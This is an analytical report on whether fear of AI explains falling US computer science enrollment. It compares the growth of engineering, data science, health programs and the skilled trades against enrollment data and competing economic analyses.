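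The two data science majors now enroll 35,000 students, up from only a few hundred in 2020, while the loss of 54,000 occurred in one year. Dividing 35,000 by 54,000 therefore overstates data science's share of the loss, at two-thirds, because it compares five years of growth with one year of decline. If the growth was spread evenly over the five years, it came to about 7,000 students a year, or 13 percent of the loss. Even if the two majors doubled in size in the last year, they would account for no more than a third.

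Converting engineering's 7.3 percent growth into a number of students requires an estimate of its 2024 enrollment. Computing fell from the fourth-largest undergraduate field to the sixth in 2025, so two fields overtook it. Biology was one, judging from its reported growth of nearly 23,000 students, or 3.7 percent. If engineering was the other, it had fewer students than computing in 2024 and more in 2025. Given its growth rate, engineering would have had between about 565,000 and 660,000 students in 2024.

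| Field, undergraduates at four-year colleges | Calculation | Change in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and information sciences | 606,100 − 659,700 | −53,600 |
| Data science and analytics | 35,000 ÷ 5 | about +7,000 |
| Engineering | 7.3% of 565,000 to 660,000 | +41,000 to +48,000 |

The two gains total 48,000 to 55,000 students, close to the whole loss. However, engineering would have gained around 7,000 students just by growing as fast as undergraduate enrollment overall, and it had been growing steadily for several years. The gains are therefore an upper limit on how many students moved from computing into these fields. Researchers also cannot tell from the totals alone whether the same people moved. They would need to know what each engineering student had previously planned to study.

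New AI degrees make the count even less certain, because the national data include some of them in computer science and not others. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology says its major in AI and decision-making is now the second-largest on campus, and the University of South Florida enrolled more than 3,000 students in a new college of AI and cybersecurity, according to TechCrunch's *The great computer science exodus (and where students are going instead)*. Computing enrollment did not fall at the University of California, San Diego, the only campus in the UC system to have launched an AI major. About one in five applications to its computer science department over two years was for the AI program.

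A student who chooses AI over computer science is moving toward the technology, and one who chooses data science is not avoiding it. AI may also reduce the number of computer science majors for reasons other than fear. David Watts, who directs an AI institute at Colby College in Maine, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that students are realizing they can learn technology without majoring in computer science. A psychology student who can build a tool with an AI assistant has less need for a second degree in programming.

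The growth in mechanical engineering is harder to interpret. Its enrollment rose 11 percent in fall 2025, and electrical engineering's rose 14 percent. Professors told Ovide and Van Dam that students may consider engineering more versatile in an economy full of AI. An admissions consultant in California described parents steering their children toward fields that feel "more tangible". Both accounts describe a reaction to AI, but the professors and the consultant were guessing at students' motives.

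### Layoffs, foreign students and the end of a boom

Universities awarded about five times as many four-year computer science degrees in 2024 as in 2008. A field that grows so fast eventually produces more graduates than employers want, and it can become unpleasant to study. At the University of Michigan, where the number of computer science majors has fallen by 48 percent, nearly 1,200 undergraduates took one required course in the winter of 2024, and the teaching staff could not answer all their questions. Gavin O'Malley, a student from Houston, told Ovide and Van Dam that competition from other applicants was probably the biggest reason he chose mechanical engineering. He had also seen jokes online about unemployed programmers.

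Large technology companies laid off workers and hired fewer graduates in the same years that AI became able to write code. Ovide and Van Dam attribute much of the weak job market to excess hiring during the pandemic and to companies trying to do more with fewer people. Speaking to MarketWatch, Mehran Sahami, who chairs computer science at Stanford, attributed a decline of roughly 10 percent in the major there to the layoffs and to the belief that AI will write more of the code. Matthew Holsapple of the Clearinghouse also mentioned both AI and the news of layoffs in an interview reported by WYSU (2026).

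AI and the weak job market are difficult to separate as causes, even in principle. If AI has reduced hiring and a student avoids computing because graduates cannot find jobs, AI is part of the cause even if the student never thinks about it. If the layoffs had nothing to do with AI but a student believes they did and avoids computing as a result, fear of AI is part of the cause. Enrollment falls in both cases, so enrollment figures alone cannot distinguish them.

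Foreign students matter most at the graduate level. Graduate enrollment in computing fell 14 percent to about 190,000 in fall 2025, a loss of about 31,000 students. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Fall Undergraduate Enrollment Shows Overall Growth Despite Decline at Private Colleges* (2026) reports that the number of international graduate students in all fields fell by 5.9 percent that term. That loss was probably around 10,000 students, since a fall of 4.3 percent in spring 2026 amounted to 7,000. This is only a third of the decline in computing, but computing could have lost many more international students than the net figure if other fields gained some, and colleges may not report the status of every student.

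Graduate enrollment is poor evidence of how students feel about AI, because other factors also affect it. In the departments that the Computing Research Association follows, the number of new master's students in computer science fell by 10.3 percent in 2025, while total master's enrollment fell by about 26 percent. The association attributes the difference partly to visa problems and partly to the graduation of the peak classes that entered in 2021 and 2022. In fall 2026, new federal limits on graduate student loans became another possible cause of lower enrollment.

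Foreign students account for little of the fall in undergraduate computer science enrollment. They make up about 13 percent of computer science majors in the association's survey. New international enrollment at US colleges fell by 17 percent in fall 2025, according to a newsletter by Selingo. Even if all foreign enrollment in the major, not just new enrollment, had dropped by that much, total enrollment in the major would have fallen by only about 2 percent (0.13 × 0.17).

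### What would identify the effect of AI

The timing of the fall gives some evidence about its cause. Selingo reports that computer science enrollment was 7.7 percent lower in fall 2025 than a year before but only 5.3 percent lower than in 2023, so it was still growing in 2024, by about 2.6 percent (0.947 ÷ 0.923 ≈ 1.026). Swiss teenagers changed their searches within weeks of ChatGPT's release, while American computer science enrollment began to fall almost three years later. Applying to college and declaring a major take time, but a delay that long is also consistent with a reaction to the job market, or to the much better coding systems that appeared after 2024. At a few colleges, the decline began too early for ChatGPT to have started it. The number of computer science majors peaked in 2021 at Dartmouth and in 2022 at Grinnell College in Iowa.

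Comparing new entrants with students who switch out of computer science would narrow the possible explanations further. Someone who has never taken a programming course is reacting mainly to news and advice, whereas a second-year student who leaves may have failed an exam or been turned down for internships. Most of the evidence points to fewer students entering the field. The exam figures, enrollment in beginners' courses at Williams and the number of new majors in the Computing Research Association's survey all fell sharply. At the University of Vermont, applications to computer science have dropped by more than half in two years, while those to mechanical engineering have risen by more than 20 percent.

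Dropping out of college accounts for little of the decline. Among students who entered bachelor's programs in fall 2024, 85.0 percent of those in computer science were still enrolled at a college a year later. This was the lowest rate among the ten largest fields, but it had fallen only 1.3 percentage points in two years. The rate does not show who changed majors, because a student who switches from computer science to economics still counts as enrolled. Data on changes of major by year of study would be far more useful, and the Clearinghouse could publish them.

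Comparing colleges might also help separate the effect of fear about AI from that of weak hiring. Revelio Labs, a company that analyzes workforce data, ranked departments by how many graduates they placed in prestigious, well-paid technology jobs. The share of students majoring in computer science is falling fastest in the top 25 departments and has stayed roughly flat outside the top 150. One might expect the weakest departments to see the largest falls if students were simply responding to their chance of finding a job, but students at the top colleges may have had more to lose, since the largest employers hired many of them, and they have other well-paid options. Revelio Labs connects the pattern to changes in how much more computer science graduates earn than other graduates of the same school.

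Students' stated reasons would be the most direct evidence, but Gallup asked only about AI. A better survey would find students who listed computer science on an application and then chose something else, and ask them about layoffs, competition for places and course difficulty as well as AI. It could also ask what they think caused the layoffs. Szymon Rusinkiewicz, who chairs computer science at Princeton, says in *Computer Science Majors Decline, Consistent with Nationwide Trends* (Opperman, 2025) that the perception of AI taking jobs does not quite match reality. An information experiment could test how much that perception matters by showing some undecided applicants the evidence on why technology companies cut jobs.

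## Testing whether students are avoiding AI-exposed fields in general

If students are avoiding AI-exposed work in general, and not just computer science, enrollment should also be weakening in fields like accounting and statistics, and growing fastest where exposure is low. Two analyses from June 2026 tested this with much the same Clearinghouse enrollment figures, up to fall 2025, and reached opposite conclusions.

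### Two analyses of the same enrollment figures

In an analysis for the Economic Innovation Group, Eckhardt and Goldschlag sorted 39 groups of degrees into fifths by field exposure, the average AI exposure of the jobs their graduates enter. Enrollment in the most exposed fifth was 8 percent higher in 2025 than in 2017. Computer science enrollment fell in the last year, but growth in engineering and other exposed fields more than offset the decline. The researchers concluded that undergraduates were moving toward exposed degrees.

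The 8 percent growth since 2017 is weak evidence about AI, because five of the eight years came before ChatGPT. Enrollment could have grown by 12 percent up to 2022 and then fallen by 3.6 percent, and it would still be 8 percent higher than in 2017. The latest year is more informative, and enrollment in the most exposed fifth of fields rose only slightly that year.

Eckhardt and Goldschlag also fitted a straight line relating each degree group's exposure to its change in enrollment between 2024 and 2025. The slope is −17.17, with a standard error of 8.97. Exposure runs from 0 to 1, so a field that scores 0.1 higher than another would be expected to grow by about 1.7 percentage points less. The 95 percent confidence interval is

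−17.17 ± 1.96 × 8.97 = −34.8 to +0.4

which just includes zero. If exposure made no difference, chance alone would produce a slope at least this far from zero about 6 percent of the time, slightly above the usual 5 percent limit. The Group therefore reports the trend as statistically insignificant. But nearly the whole interval is negative, and its lower end would mean a strong move away from exposed fields, so the result is not evidence that students aren't reacting.

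Goldman Sachs economists led by Pierfrancesco Mei did report a move away from risky fields, in a note quoted in *20 College Majors Most Exposed To AI Job Disruption* (Durden, 2026). They scored more than 180 majors for displacement risk and compared the scores with enrollment in four-year programs since 2020. The scores had no statistically significant relationship with enrollment before the 2024–25 academic year, but enrollment weakened in the riskier majors in 2025–26.

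*College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) found that enrollment fell by over 1 percent in majors that combine high displacement risk with weak recent job growth, and rose by about 3 percent in majors with low risk and strong job growth. Lichtenberg calls this the first statistically significant evidence that students are changing their choices in response to AI. He also describes students as abandoning the most exposed majors, but the average changes are too small to call abandonment.

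In both analyses, fields where AI can do more of the work grew less in the latest year. One result fell just short of the significance threshold and the other passed it, but this does not mean they contradict each other. The teams disagree about whether this is a general movement, largely because they classified and counted the fields differently.

### How the methods differ

| | Economic Innovation Group | Goldman Sachs |
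|---|---|---|
| Score for each occupation | Share of tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up | Likelihood that AI automation displaces workers |
| Fields | 39 groups of degrees | More than 180 majors |
| Graduates used to link fields to jobs | Aged 22–27, in 2009–19 | Aged 21–30 in full-time jobs, in 2022–24 |
| Enrollment compared | 2017 to 2025, and 2024 to 2025 | Yearly changes since 2020, up to 2025–26 |
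| Weighting of occupations | By share of the field's graduates | By share of the major's graduates |
| Summary of enrollment | Total for each fifth, and a line across degree groups | Average change across majors |
| Engineering | Highly exposed | Relatively low risk |

The Group found that young graduates' occupations had hardly changed through 2024, so the difference in graduates' years probably has little effect on the rankings.

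The number of fields matters more, because splitting one shrinking field into several shrinking majors puts more points at the risky end of the chart. Computing is one of the Group's 39 degree groups, but a list of more than 180 majors includes several computing majors. According to the National Student Clearinghouse, nearly every major group within computing lost students in spring 2026. A simple significance test treats each major as separate evidence, although the same layoffs and news affect all the computing majors.

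Totals and simple averages are both valid measures, but they weight majors differently, which can also change the result. A total gives a large field like business far more weight than a small one, so it describes where most students are going. A simple average gives a major with 5,000 students as much weight as one with 500,000, so it describes what is happening to the typical major.

### Why the answer depends on engineering

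Engineering can be highly exposed to AI and still carry a low risk of displacement, because an exposure score does not distinguish between AI replacing workers and AI assisting them. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost and Those It May Disrupt* reports that employment is falling in occupations where AI is likely to replace workers and rising where it is more likely to assist them.

A simplified example shows how much the classification matters. Suppose computer science starts with 600,000 students and loses 8 percent (48,000), engineering starts with 700,000 and gains 7 percent (49,000), and health starts with 1,500,000 and gains 3 percent (45,000).

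| | Engineering counted as exposed | Engineering counted as less exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed group | 1,300,000 students, +0.1% | 600,000 students, −8.0% |
| Less exposed group | 1,500,000 students, +3.0% | 2,200,000 students, +4.3% |
| Gap | 2.9 points | 12.3 points |

The same student choices can support opposite conclusions, depending on whether engineering is classified as an AI-exposed field. If it is, enrollment in exposed fields is flat, suggesting that students are not avoiding them. If engineering is moved to the other group, exposed enrollment falls by 8 percent and students appear to be avoiding those fields.

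Even the same task ratings can rank engineering and business differently, depending on what they are applied to. Light and the Group both use the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. The Group applies them to the jobs that graduates hold, which makes both fields highly exposed. In the June 2026 version of the paper, Light applies them to the tasks in course descriptions, such as "analyze data" or "write essays", and both fields rank lower. Computer science ranks near the top with either method.

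None of these rankings measures what students believe. A student who thinks AI threatens programmers but not engineers may switch from computer science to engineering because of AI. The Group's measure counts both fields as exposed, so the switch doesn't change the total for exposed fields.

### How much of the pattern is computing

A large fall in one highly exposed field can make it look as if students are avoiding exposed fields in general. Suppose ten fields have exposure scores from 0.20 to 0.65, in steps of 0.05. The nine least exposed fields each grow by 2 percent, while computer science, the most exposed, shrinks by 8 percent. A line fitted to growth against exposure has a slope of about −10.9 with all ten fields included, but zero without computer science.

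Any single field has less influence on the slope when there are 39 of them, unless the researchers give larger fields more weight. The Group does not report the slope with computing excluded. Recalculating it that way would be a simple and useful check, since computing combines high exposure with an unusually large loss.

Goldman's average has the same problem. In its data, computer science and computer programming each lost more than 10 percent. If the group of high-risk majors with weak job growth contained 20 majors, all counted equally, two losses of 10 percent would produce an average fall of 1 percent even if the other 18 did not change. If it contained 45 majors, the other 43 would have to fall by about 0.6 percent on average to produce the same result. Weighting by enrollment would make the average depend even more on computer science because it is a very large major.

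Enrollment is growing in some fields with high AI risk. Business enrollment rose in fall 2025, although the Group rates business as highly exposed and Goldman finds elevated displacement risk in majors that lead to professional and business services. Statistics is among the riskiest majors on Goldman's list, yet the closely related majors of data science and data analytics have grown quickly. This growth would not have happened if students were avoiding every field with a high score.

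Goldman's comparison also combines AI risk with recent job growth. The Federal Reserve note on field exposure cites research from long before concerns about chatbots, which shows that students move toward fields connected to growing industries. The weak job market for programmers could likewise have reduced computing enrollment, whatever caused that weakness.

Separating the effect of AI risk from that of job growth requires looking at majors where the two would push enrollment in opposite directions. If students respond only to AI risk, enrollment should weaken in risky majors with strong job growth. If they respond only to job growth, enrollment should be strong in those majors and weak in safe majors with weak job growth. Comparing risky majors with poor job prospects to safe majors with good ones cannot distinguish these explanations, because both predict weaker enrollment in the risky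 majors.

Students also have a financial reason to stay in exposed fields. The Group finds that wages are highest for the most exposed degrees. It also cites *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet, Simon and colleagues, 2026), which found that graduates with a more exposed education earned more and found jobs faster after ChatGPT's launch. A student who knew this might worry about AI and still choose an exposed field.

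### Evidence from courses and syllabi

Light also used the course enrollment data to test whether students moved away from the more AI-exposed of 52 fields through the 2025–26 academic year. The analysis compares more and less exposed fields within the same college, so the growth or decline of a whole college does not affect the result. It also includes several years before ChatGPT, so it can show whether exposed fields were already declining relative to less exposed ones.

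On average, students were not avoiding AI-exposed fields in general, though these fields began to fall behind less exposed ones in 2023–24. By 2025–26, a field that was one standard deviation more exposed than another had lost about 1.5 percent of its course enrollment relative to the less exposed field since 2022–23. Light compares this difference in exposure to the gap between sociology and computer science. The effect is statistically significant and growing, but small. Light describes the overall response as limited and concentrated at research universities.

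Light's estimate is close to the Group's. If fields typically differ in exposure by 0.1, the Group's slope implies 1.7 points less growth for the more exposed field, though over one year, while Light's estimate covers three. Light presents its number as a small shift away from exposed fields, whereas the Group presented a similar result as showing no such shift.

The average trend for exposed fields before ChatGPT is less reassuring than it looks because it hid opposite trends in computer science and English, both highly exposed on Light's measure. For years, computer science grew rapidly while English shrank, so the two partly canceled each other out. When computer science stopped growing and English kept declining, the average would have turned negative even if nothing had changed in other fields. Light cites both the long decline of English and the reversal in computer science as causes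 of the result. Comparing each field with its own earlier trend would show whether anything else changed.

AI can also attract students to exposed fields if they expect chatbots to make coursework such as essays or programming assignments easier. Light's estimate combines this attraction with any fear about jobs, so it could understate how much students worry about employment. The negative result suggests that fear, or something else that discourages students, was slightly stronger than the attraction.

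How easy the coursework becomes depends on the teachers. Light collected syllabi from 25 colleges, most of them in Texas, where state law requires public institutions to post their syllabi. Before fall 2022, fewer than 1 percent of the syllabi mentioned AI tools. By fall 2025, more than half had an explicit AI policy, and most of those policies restricted how students could use AI.

Grading changed much less. Essays made up about 13 percent of the average grade in 2022–23, and their weight fell by roughly 1.4 percentage points, or about a tenth, over the next three years. Participation and presentations counted for slightly more. The weight of exams shifted more during the pandemic, by about 2.1 points in a single semester. Teachers have written rules about AI much faster than they have replaced the assignments AI can do, so coursework in exposed fields has probably become easier for students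 who ignore the rules.

The syllabi end in the 2025–26 academic year, or earlier for a few colleges. They come mainly from large public universities, which may respond differently from small private colleges. Neither the syllabi nor the course enrollments cover students who chose their courses for fall 2026, after another year of progress in AI.

### Where recent graduates work

People who had already graduated when AI became a concern could still respond by looking for other work, so the Group checked whether young graduates of AI-exposed fields were ending up in different occupations. Most computer science graduates work in computer and mathematical occupations, and the share who do was less than one percentage point lower in 2023 and 2024 than before the pandemic.

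For each degree group, Eckhardt and Goldschlag identified the three most common occupation types in 2015–19 and followed the share of young graduates who entered them. The share changed little for the most exposed degrees or for all degrees together. They also added up the sizes of the changes in all occupation shares. For example, if 5 in every 100 computer science graduates moved from computing to retail, computing would lose 5 points and retail would gain 5, for a total of 10. This total has also been fairly stable in recent years.

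These results are evidence against the idea that AI had already forced large numbers of graduates out of their fields by 2024, but they would not show several smaller changes. The Group used 24 broad types of occupation, so a graduate who hoped to develop software but took a job in technical support would still be in a computing occupation. For computer science, the three most common types include office and administrative support, so a programmer who became an office clerk would not change the share of graduates in those three types, although the total of all changes would include the move.

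New graduates are also a small part of the sample. If "young graduates" means people aged 22 to 27, the age range the Group used to calculate field exposure, the latest class makes up about a sixth of them. Even if 12 percent of that class had to leave their usual occupations, the share of all young graduates in those occupations would fall by only 2 points, so a change that began with the class of 2024 would be hard to see.

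Eckhardt and Goldschlag suggest that graduates of exposed fields may hold out for work in their field instead of taking a job elsewhere. If so, jobs could become harder to find and more graduates could be unemployed, without any change in the occupations of those who found work.

### What a better test needs

Several independent datasets show that computer science enrollment has fallen, but a general shift away from AI-exposed fields is not well established. The available estimates suggest a small shift, but they depend on how engineering is classified, and computing may account for most of the shift.

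Researchers could make the next test more convincing by choosing how to classify fields by AI exposure before they see the new enrollment figures. They should also report results for several exposure measures, with and without computing, because a decline that appears under only one measure may be a product of that measure.

A separate survey could ask students which fields they think AI threatens. Researchers could then compare enrollment with those beliefs as well as with experts' exposure scores. This would test more directly whether students are reacting to AI, since they cannot avoid a risk they do not perceive. Enrollment in a high-exposure field that students consider safe would no longer count as evidence that they are ignoring AI.

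The type of exposure matters too. In their study of graduates' jobs and earnings, Orr and colleagues distinguish exposure that helps workers from exposure that automates their work. They also measure how widely exposure varies among the jobs held by a major's graduates. Enrollment researchers could do the same.

Researchers should also analyze new entrants separately from total enrollment, and undergraduates separately from graduate students. In fall 2025, engineering enrollment rose among undergraduates but fell by 2.2 percent among graduate students, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. Combining the two groups would understate engineering's popularity among young people choosing a first degree.

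According to Higher Ed Dive, Matthew Holsapple said the Clearinghouse had not interviewed students or collected data on their motives. Chuan et al. plan an experiment that cannot measure a national trend but can test whether beliefs about AI could cause one.

Eckhardt and Goldschlag doubted that the 2026 figures would show a movement away from exposed degrees. The preliminary figures that the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center released in October only partly test that prediction. At four-year colleges, health enrollment rose by 6.2 percent while the decline in computing deepened. Students avoiding AI-exposed fields in general would produce this gap, but so would students avoiding only computing, combined with strong demand for health workers.

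The final figures are due in January 2027. A second year of data could settle whether the slope is statistically significant. If the Group found the same slope again and the two years were independent, the standard error of the average would fall to 8.97 ÷ √2 ≈ 6.3, and the slope would be clearly significant. But the years are not fully independent, because most students stay in the same major from one year to the next. Another large fall in computing could also produce the same slope by itself.

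Detailed figures for other fields will be more useful than another national average. If accounting, economics and statistics also grow more slowly than their earlier trends predict, especially where hiring remains strong, that will be much better evidence of a general reaction to AI. If they hold steady while computing falls again, researchers should look for the explanation in computing itself.

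## Judging the move toward skilled trades, health care and other work thought safe

News reports often describe young people escaping AI by going into health care or the skilled trades, such as electrical work, plumbing, welding and vehicle repair. Most of this work has a low AI exposure score, since a chatbot can't rewire a house or turn a patient in bed. Enrollment in both has grown for several years, but in the trades the growth began before ChatGPT was released and has not clearly sped up since.

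### The size of the shift

The most quoted figure is enrollment at high-vocational colleges, the National Student Clearinghouse's category for public two-year colleges that concentrate on vocational and trade programs. These colleges had 871,000 students in spring 2025, 91,000 more than a year earlier and almost 20 percent more than in spring 2020, according to the Clearinghouse's *Postsecondary Spring Enrollment Continues Progress Toward Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025). The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center reports that they gained another 24,000 students, or 2.8 percent, by spring 2026. Higher Ed Dive mistakenly gave 871,000 as the increase since 2020. The increase was about 145,000, equal to a little under 1 percent of the country's 15.3 million undergraduates.

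The methodological notes to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends Report* (2026) define a "high-vocational" college as one that gives at least 53.8 percent of its awards in career and technical fields. The label doesn't show what each student is studying, since up to 46 percent of the awards can be academic, and career and technical fields include business and computing as well as welding. But the Clearinghouse's totals may also miss people who learn a trade at a small private school or a union training center, because its coverage figures refer to colleges that grant degrees.

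Growth in certificates, which students can often earn in a year or less, is easy to exaggerate. Community colleges (public two-year colleges) had 752,000 certificate students in fall 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). This was 28.3 percent more than in fall 2021, or growth of about 6.4 percent a year, though some press reports give the 28 percent as one year's growth. Across all types of college, certificate enrollment rose by only 1.9 percent between fall 2024 and fall 2025. The Hill's *College enrollment now higher than pre-pandemic levels* gives a similar figure, 28.5 percent, for the five years from 2019 to 2024. The two periods overlap, so the figures cannot be added together.

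Certificate enrollment figures also change a lot between releases. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Preliminary Fall Report Shows Steady Undergraduate Enrollment Growth* (2025) first put growth for fall 2025 at 6.6 percent, more than three times the final figure. In spring 2026, certificate enrollment grew by 10.2 percent. These totals do not measure a move into manual work, because students earn certificates in office skills and computing as well as in trades and health care.

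Four-year colleges have not shrunk as vocational programs have grown. In spring 2026, certificate programs gained 86,000 students and bachelor's programs gained 85,000, according to The Washington Times (2026). That was growth of 10.2 percent for certificate programs but only 1 percent for bachelor's programs, which have far more students. First-year enrollment at four-year colleges barely changed in fall 2025, as public colleges gained 18,000 students and private ones lost about 20,000. Community colleges gained only 4,000 first-year students.

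In *Americans may have soured on college*, Barshay (2026) finds that the share of new high-school graduates going straight to college was also stable. At schools with few poor students, 74 percent went straight to a two- or four-year college in fall 2025, up from 73 percent the year before. At high-poverty schools, the share was 51 percent in both years.

In preliminary figures for fall 2026, undergraduate enrollment rose by 1.2 percent at community colleges and 0.3 percent at public four-year colleges, and did not rise at private nonprofit ones. According to Palmer and Knott, Matthew Holsapple of the Clearinghouse told reporters that the important change was the end of broad growth rather than a widespread decline.

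### Growth that began before ChatGPT

Eight months before ChatGPT came out, Michigan Public (2022) described a boom in trade programs such as heating, air conditioning and automotive repair, although public two-year colleges as a whole had lost about 750,000 students since the pandemic began. ACTE (2022), an association for career and technical education, reported large increases that spring in construction and in mechanic and repair programs. A short news item from WMOI (2024), an Illinois radio station, gives Clearinghouse figures for 2023. University Business' *Community colleges, certificates shine as fall enrollment hits 3-year stride* gives the two-year growth in mechanic and repair programs, from which the fall 2024 figure below is calculated. Community College Daily's *Certificate programs continue to lead enrollment growth* (2026) gives the spring 2026 figure for those programs.

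| Change from a year earlier | High-vocational colleges | Construction programs | Mechanic and repair programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | – | +19.3% | +11.5% |
| 2023 | +16% | +23% | +7% |
| Fall 2024, preliminary | – | – | +11% |
| Spring 2025 | +11.7% | – | – |
| Fall 2025, preliminary | – | – | +10.4% |
| Spring 2026 | +2.8% | – | +9.8% |

Enrollment in mechanic and repair programs grew by 11.5 percent in the year before ChatGPT and by 7 to 11 percent a year afterwards. If fear of AI had drawn a new rush of students into these trades, growth should have increased. Enrollment at colleges with a strong vocational focus fits that explanation even less well. Its growth fell from 11.7 percent in spring 2025 to 2.8 percent in spring 2026, while AI systems became much more capable and young people more pessimistic about jobs. Community colleges that mainly prepare students to transfer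 to a four-year college grew by 5.5 percent in the year to spring 2026.

AI could still have prolonged the enrollment growth. A rebound from the pandemic should fade after a year or two, but mechanic and repair programs were still growing by almost 10 percent in 2026. It's impossible to tell from enrollment totals whether AI contributed, because nobody knows how long the growth would have lasted without it.

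### Other reasons for the growth

Trade courses are hard to teach online, and ACTE suggested in 2022 that students who had put them off during the pandemic were now enrolling. But construction programs were already back to their pre-pandemic size by spring 2022, so postponed enrollment does not easily explain the 23 percent growth in 2023.

Attitudes toward college may have changed more permanently. A person quoted in AFP's *'Job forever'* (2026) recalls that before the pandemic "people weren't really talking about going to trade school". According to a Gallup poll that Barshay cites, only 31 percent of Americans called a college education "very important" in August 2026, down from 70 percent in 2013, nine years before ChatGPT was released.

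Cost is another likely reason. Students told Fortune (2023) that trade programs were often cheaper than a four-year degree and led more clearly to a job. Axios' *Gen Z is building an AI-resistant college backup plan* (2026) also mentions the price and doubtful payoff of college. Its main source, Jason Altmire, heads an association of career colleges, which benefit when young people choose a trade.

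Much of the growth at community colleges comes from high-school students taking college courses. Their number rose by 103,056 in spring 2026, according to Community College Daily. That is about 60 percent of the colleges' total gain of roughly 173,000. *Fall 2025 enrollment data* puts their share of the previous fall's gain at 38.4 percent. These teenagers haven't turned down a four-year degree, and many will go on to one. The published totals do not show how many of them take trade courses.

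Government funding will make later figures harder to interpret. Since July 2026, Pell grants, the main federal aid for lower-income students, can also pay for approved job-training programs as short as eight weeks. The change came too late to affect spring 2026 enrollment, but any later rise in enrollment in short trade courses could reflect the lower price. The Department of Labor has also awarded more than $229 million to expand apprenticeships in fields such as shipbuilding and nuclear energy, according to the White House's *Powering America's Future* (2026).

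AGC (2026), an association of building contractors, reports that hourly pay for most construction workers averaged $38.08 in December 2025, up 4.5 percent in a year, compared with 3.6 percent for similar workers across the private sector. Unemployment among new college graduates reached 9.5 percent in September 2025, its highest since 2021. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the weak entry-level job market had pushed more young people toward community colleges and trade schools. As with computer science, it is unclear how much of that weakness AI caused.

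### Health care

Health programs have gained far more students than trade programs. In spring 2026, community colleges added 53,628 students in health programs and 11,934 in mechanic and repair programs, and lost 24,679 in computing. Undergraduate health enrollment grew by 6.0 to 7.1 percent that spring, depending on the type of college. Health enrollment had by then risen at every level and type of college for three years in a row, starting in spring 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's launch. That timing fits a reaction to AI better than the timing of growth in the trades does.

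Preliminary fall 2026 figures from the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center show enrollment in health programs rising 6.2 percent at four-year colleges and 4.3 percent at two-year colleges. The two-year increase is well below the 10.1 percent in the first estimate a year earlier, although overall community college enrollment growth also slowed, from 4.0 to 1.2 percent.

AI is only one possible cause. An aging population needs more care whatever happens to office work, and some students may have returned to nursing after the pandemic put them off. Comparing health programs would help show whether AI plays a part. Medical billing and coding is desk work that language AI does well, whereas nursing assistants mostly provide physical care. If students were avoiding AI, nursing assistant programs should grow faster than billing and coding programs. Researchers could check this with the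 Clearinghouse's national enrollment data, which now cover fairly narrow fields.

Health programs can be difficult to get into. Nursing programs, for example, have limited places because students need instructors and supervised practice in hospitals. When a program is full, more applicants mean more rejections, as in computer science at Berkeley. Growth of 6 percent a year in health enrollment suggests that colleges have found room for more students overall. But that category includes fields from public health to dental assisting and, at many colleges, students taking preliminary courses in the hope of getting into nursing. Those who don't get in may have credits that count for little in another field. Leaving nursing later is also costly because the skills are so specific.

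### Young workers who retrain

Keon Davis was in his third year of a marketing degree at the University of Wisconsin-Madison when ChatGPT appeared. In a summer internship, he watched it automate some of his tasks, such as writing outreach emails and researching consumers. Partly for this reason, he gave up on marketing a few months before graduating in May 2024 and joined Teach for America, which places graduates in schools. He now teaches third grade in New York. Building trust with students and helping them believe in themselves "cannot be automated", he told Yoder (2026) in *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs*.

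Others have left jobs they already had. *These Are the Jobs Young People Are Choosing* (Small, 2026) describes Jackson Curtis, 28, who is leaving insurance after three and a half years to become a firefighter because he fears losing his office job to AI. *She went to college to become a social worker* (Hsu, 2026) reports on college graduates who have entered trade apprenticeships for job security. By Davis's reasoning, social work should be hard to automate too, so fear of AI does not obviously explain a move from social work to a trade.

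Such cases show that some young people retrain because of AI, but not how many. Yoder found little research on the question. The closest thing to a national figure comes from a SurveyMonkey poll, in which 3 percent of workers of all ages said they were switching to a trade or manual job because of AI. That would be nearly 5 million of the roughly 160 million American workers. Community colleges had only about 768,000 certificate students in spring 2026, including those training for office and health jobs. Many manual jobs require no course, but employers could hardly have hired 5 million newcomers without anyone noticing. The 3 percent probably includes people who have only looked into a change and some who answered carelessly.

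Individual teaching programs report strong growth. Enrollment at Teach for America increased by 43 percent from 2022 to 2025. Applications to Teachers of Tomorrow, which trains people from other careers, were 30 percent higher in 2026 than in 2025. Its chief executive, Heath Morrison, told Yoder that many new participants had feared AI would eliminate their previous jobs. He did not say how many, and the company benefits from presenting teaching as safe from AI. Teach for America's figure starts from 2022, when a staff shortage meant graduates had plenty of other offers.

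The number of people aged 24 and under in registered apprenticeships, which combine paid work with classes, rose by 20 percent between 2022 and 2024. A US apprentice needs an employer to provide the job, so this growth depends on firms' decisions and public subsidies as well as on what young people want. Older office workers' interest in the trades has other causes too, including burnout, according to *Burnout is pushing office workers toward trade careers* (Tilo, 2026).

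Retraining may also fail. Work Shift (2026) reports that many experts doubt it can solve displacement, often citing the lackluster results of US job-training programs. Exposure scores also don't clearly support Davis's view of teaching, since the Federal Reserve note ranks mathematics teaching high in exposure. Schools may still employ as many teachers as before, but someone who chooses teaching to avoid working with AI might be disappointed.

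### Openings, turnover and pay in the trades

Rogelberg (2026), in *'A very leaky pipeline'*, reports that the nonprofits Jobs for the Future and the Burning Glass Institute expect 1.7 million openings in the skilled trades every year through 2035. Few of these are new jobs, since the forecast includes a net increase of 600,000 positions over the whole period, or about 60,000 a year. Nearly a quarter of the country's 18 million trade workers are 55 or older, and their retirements would create at most 450,000 vacancies a year if all of them retired within ten years.

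60,000 + 450,000 = 510,000

Most of the other 1.2 million or so openings a year must come from younger people leaving. A beginner therefore has a good chance of finding an opening, but the large number of openings also suggests that many people do not stay. Matt Sigelman, who heads the Burning Glass Institute, compares the trades to a bathtub with a faucet and a drain. Recruiting more students will not work well if they leave within a few years, and Rogelberg names keeping young workers as a particular problem.

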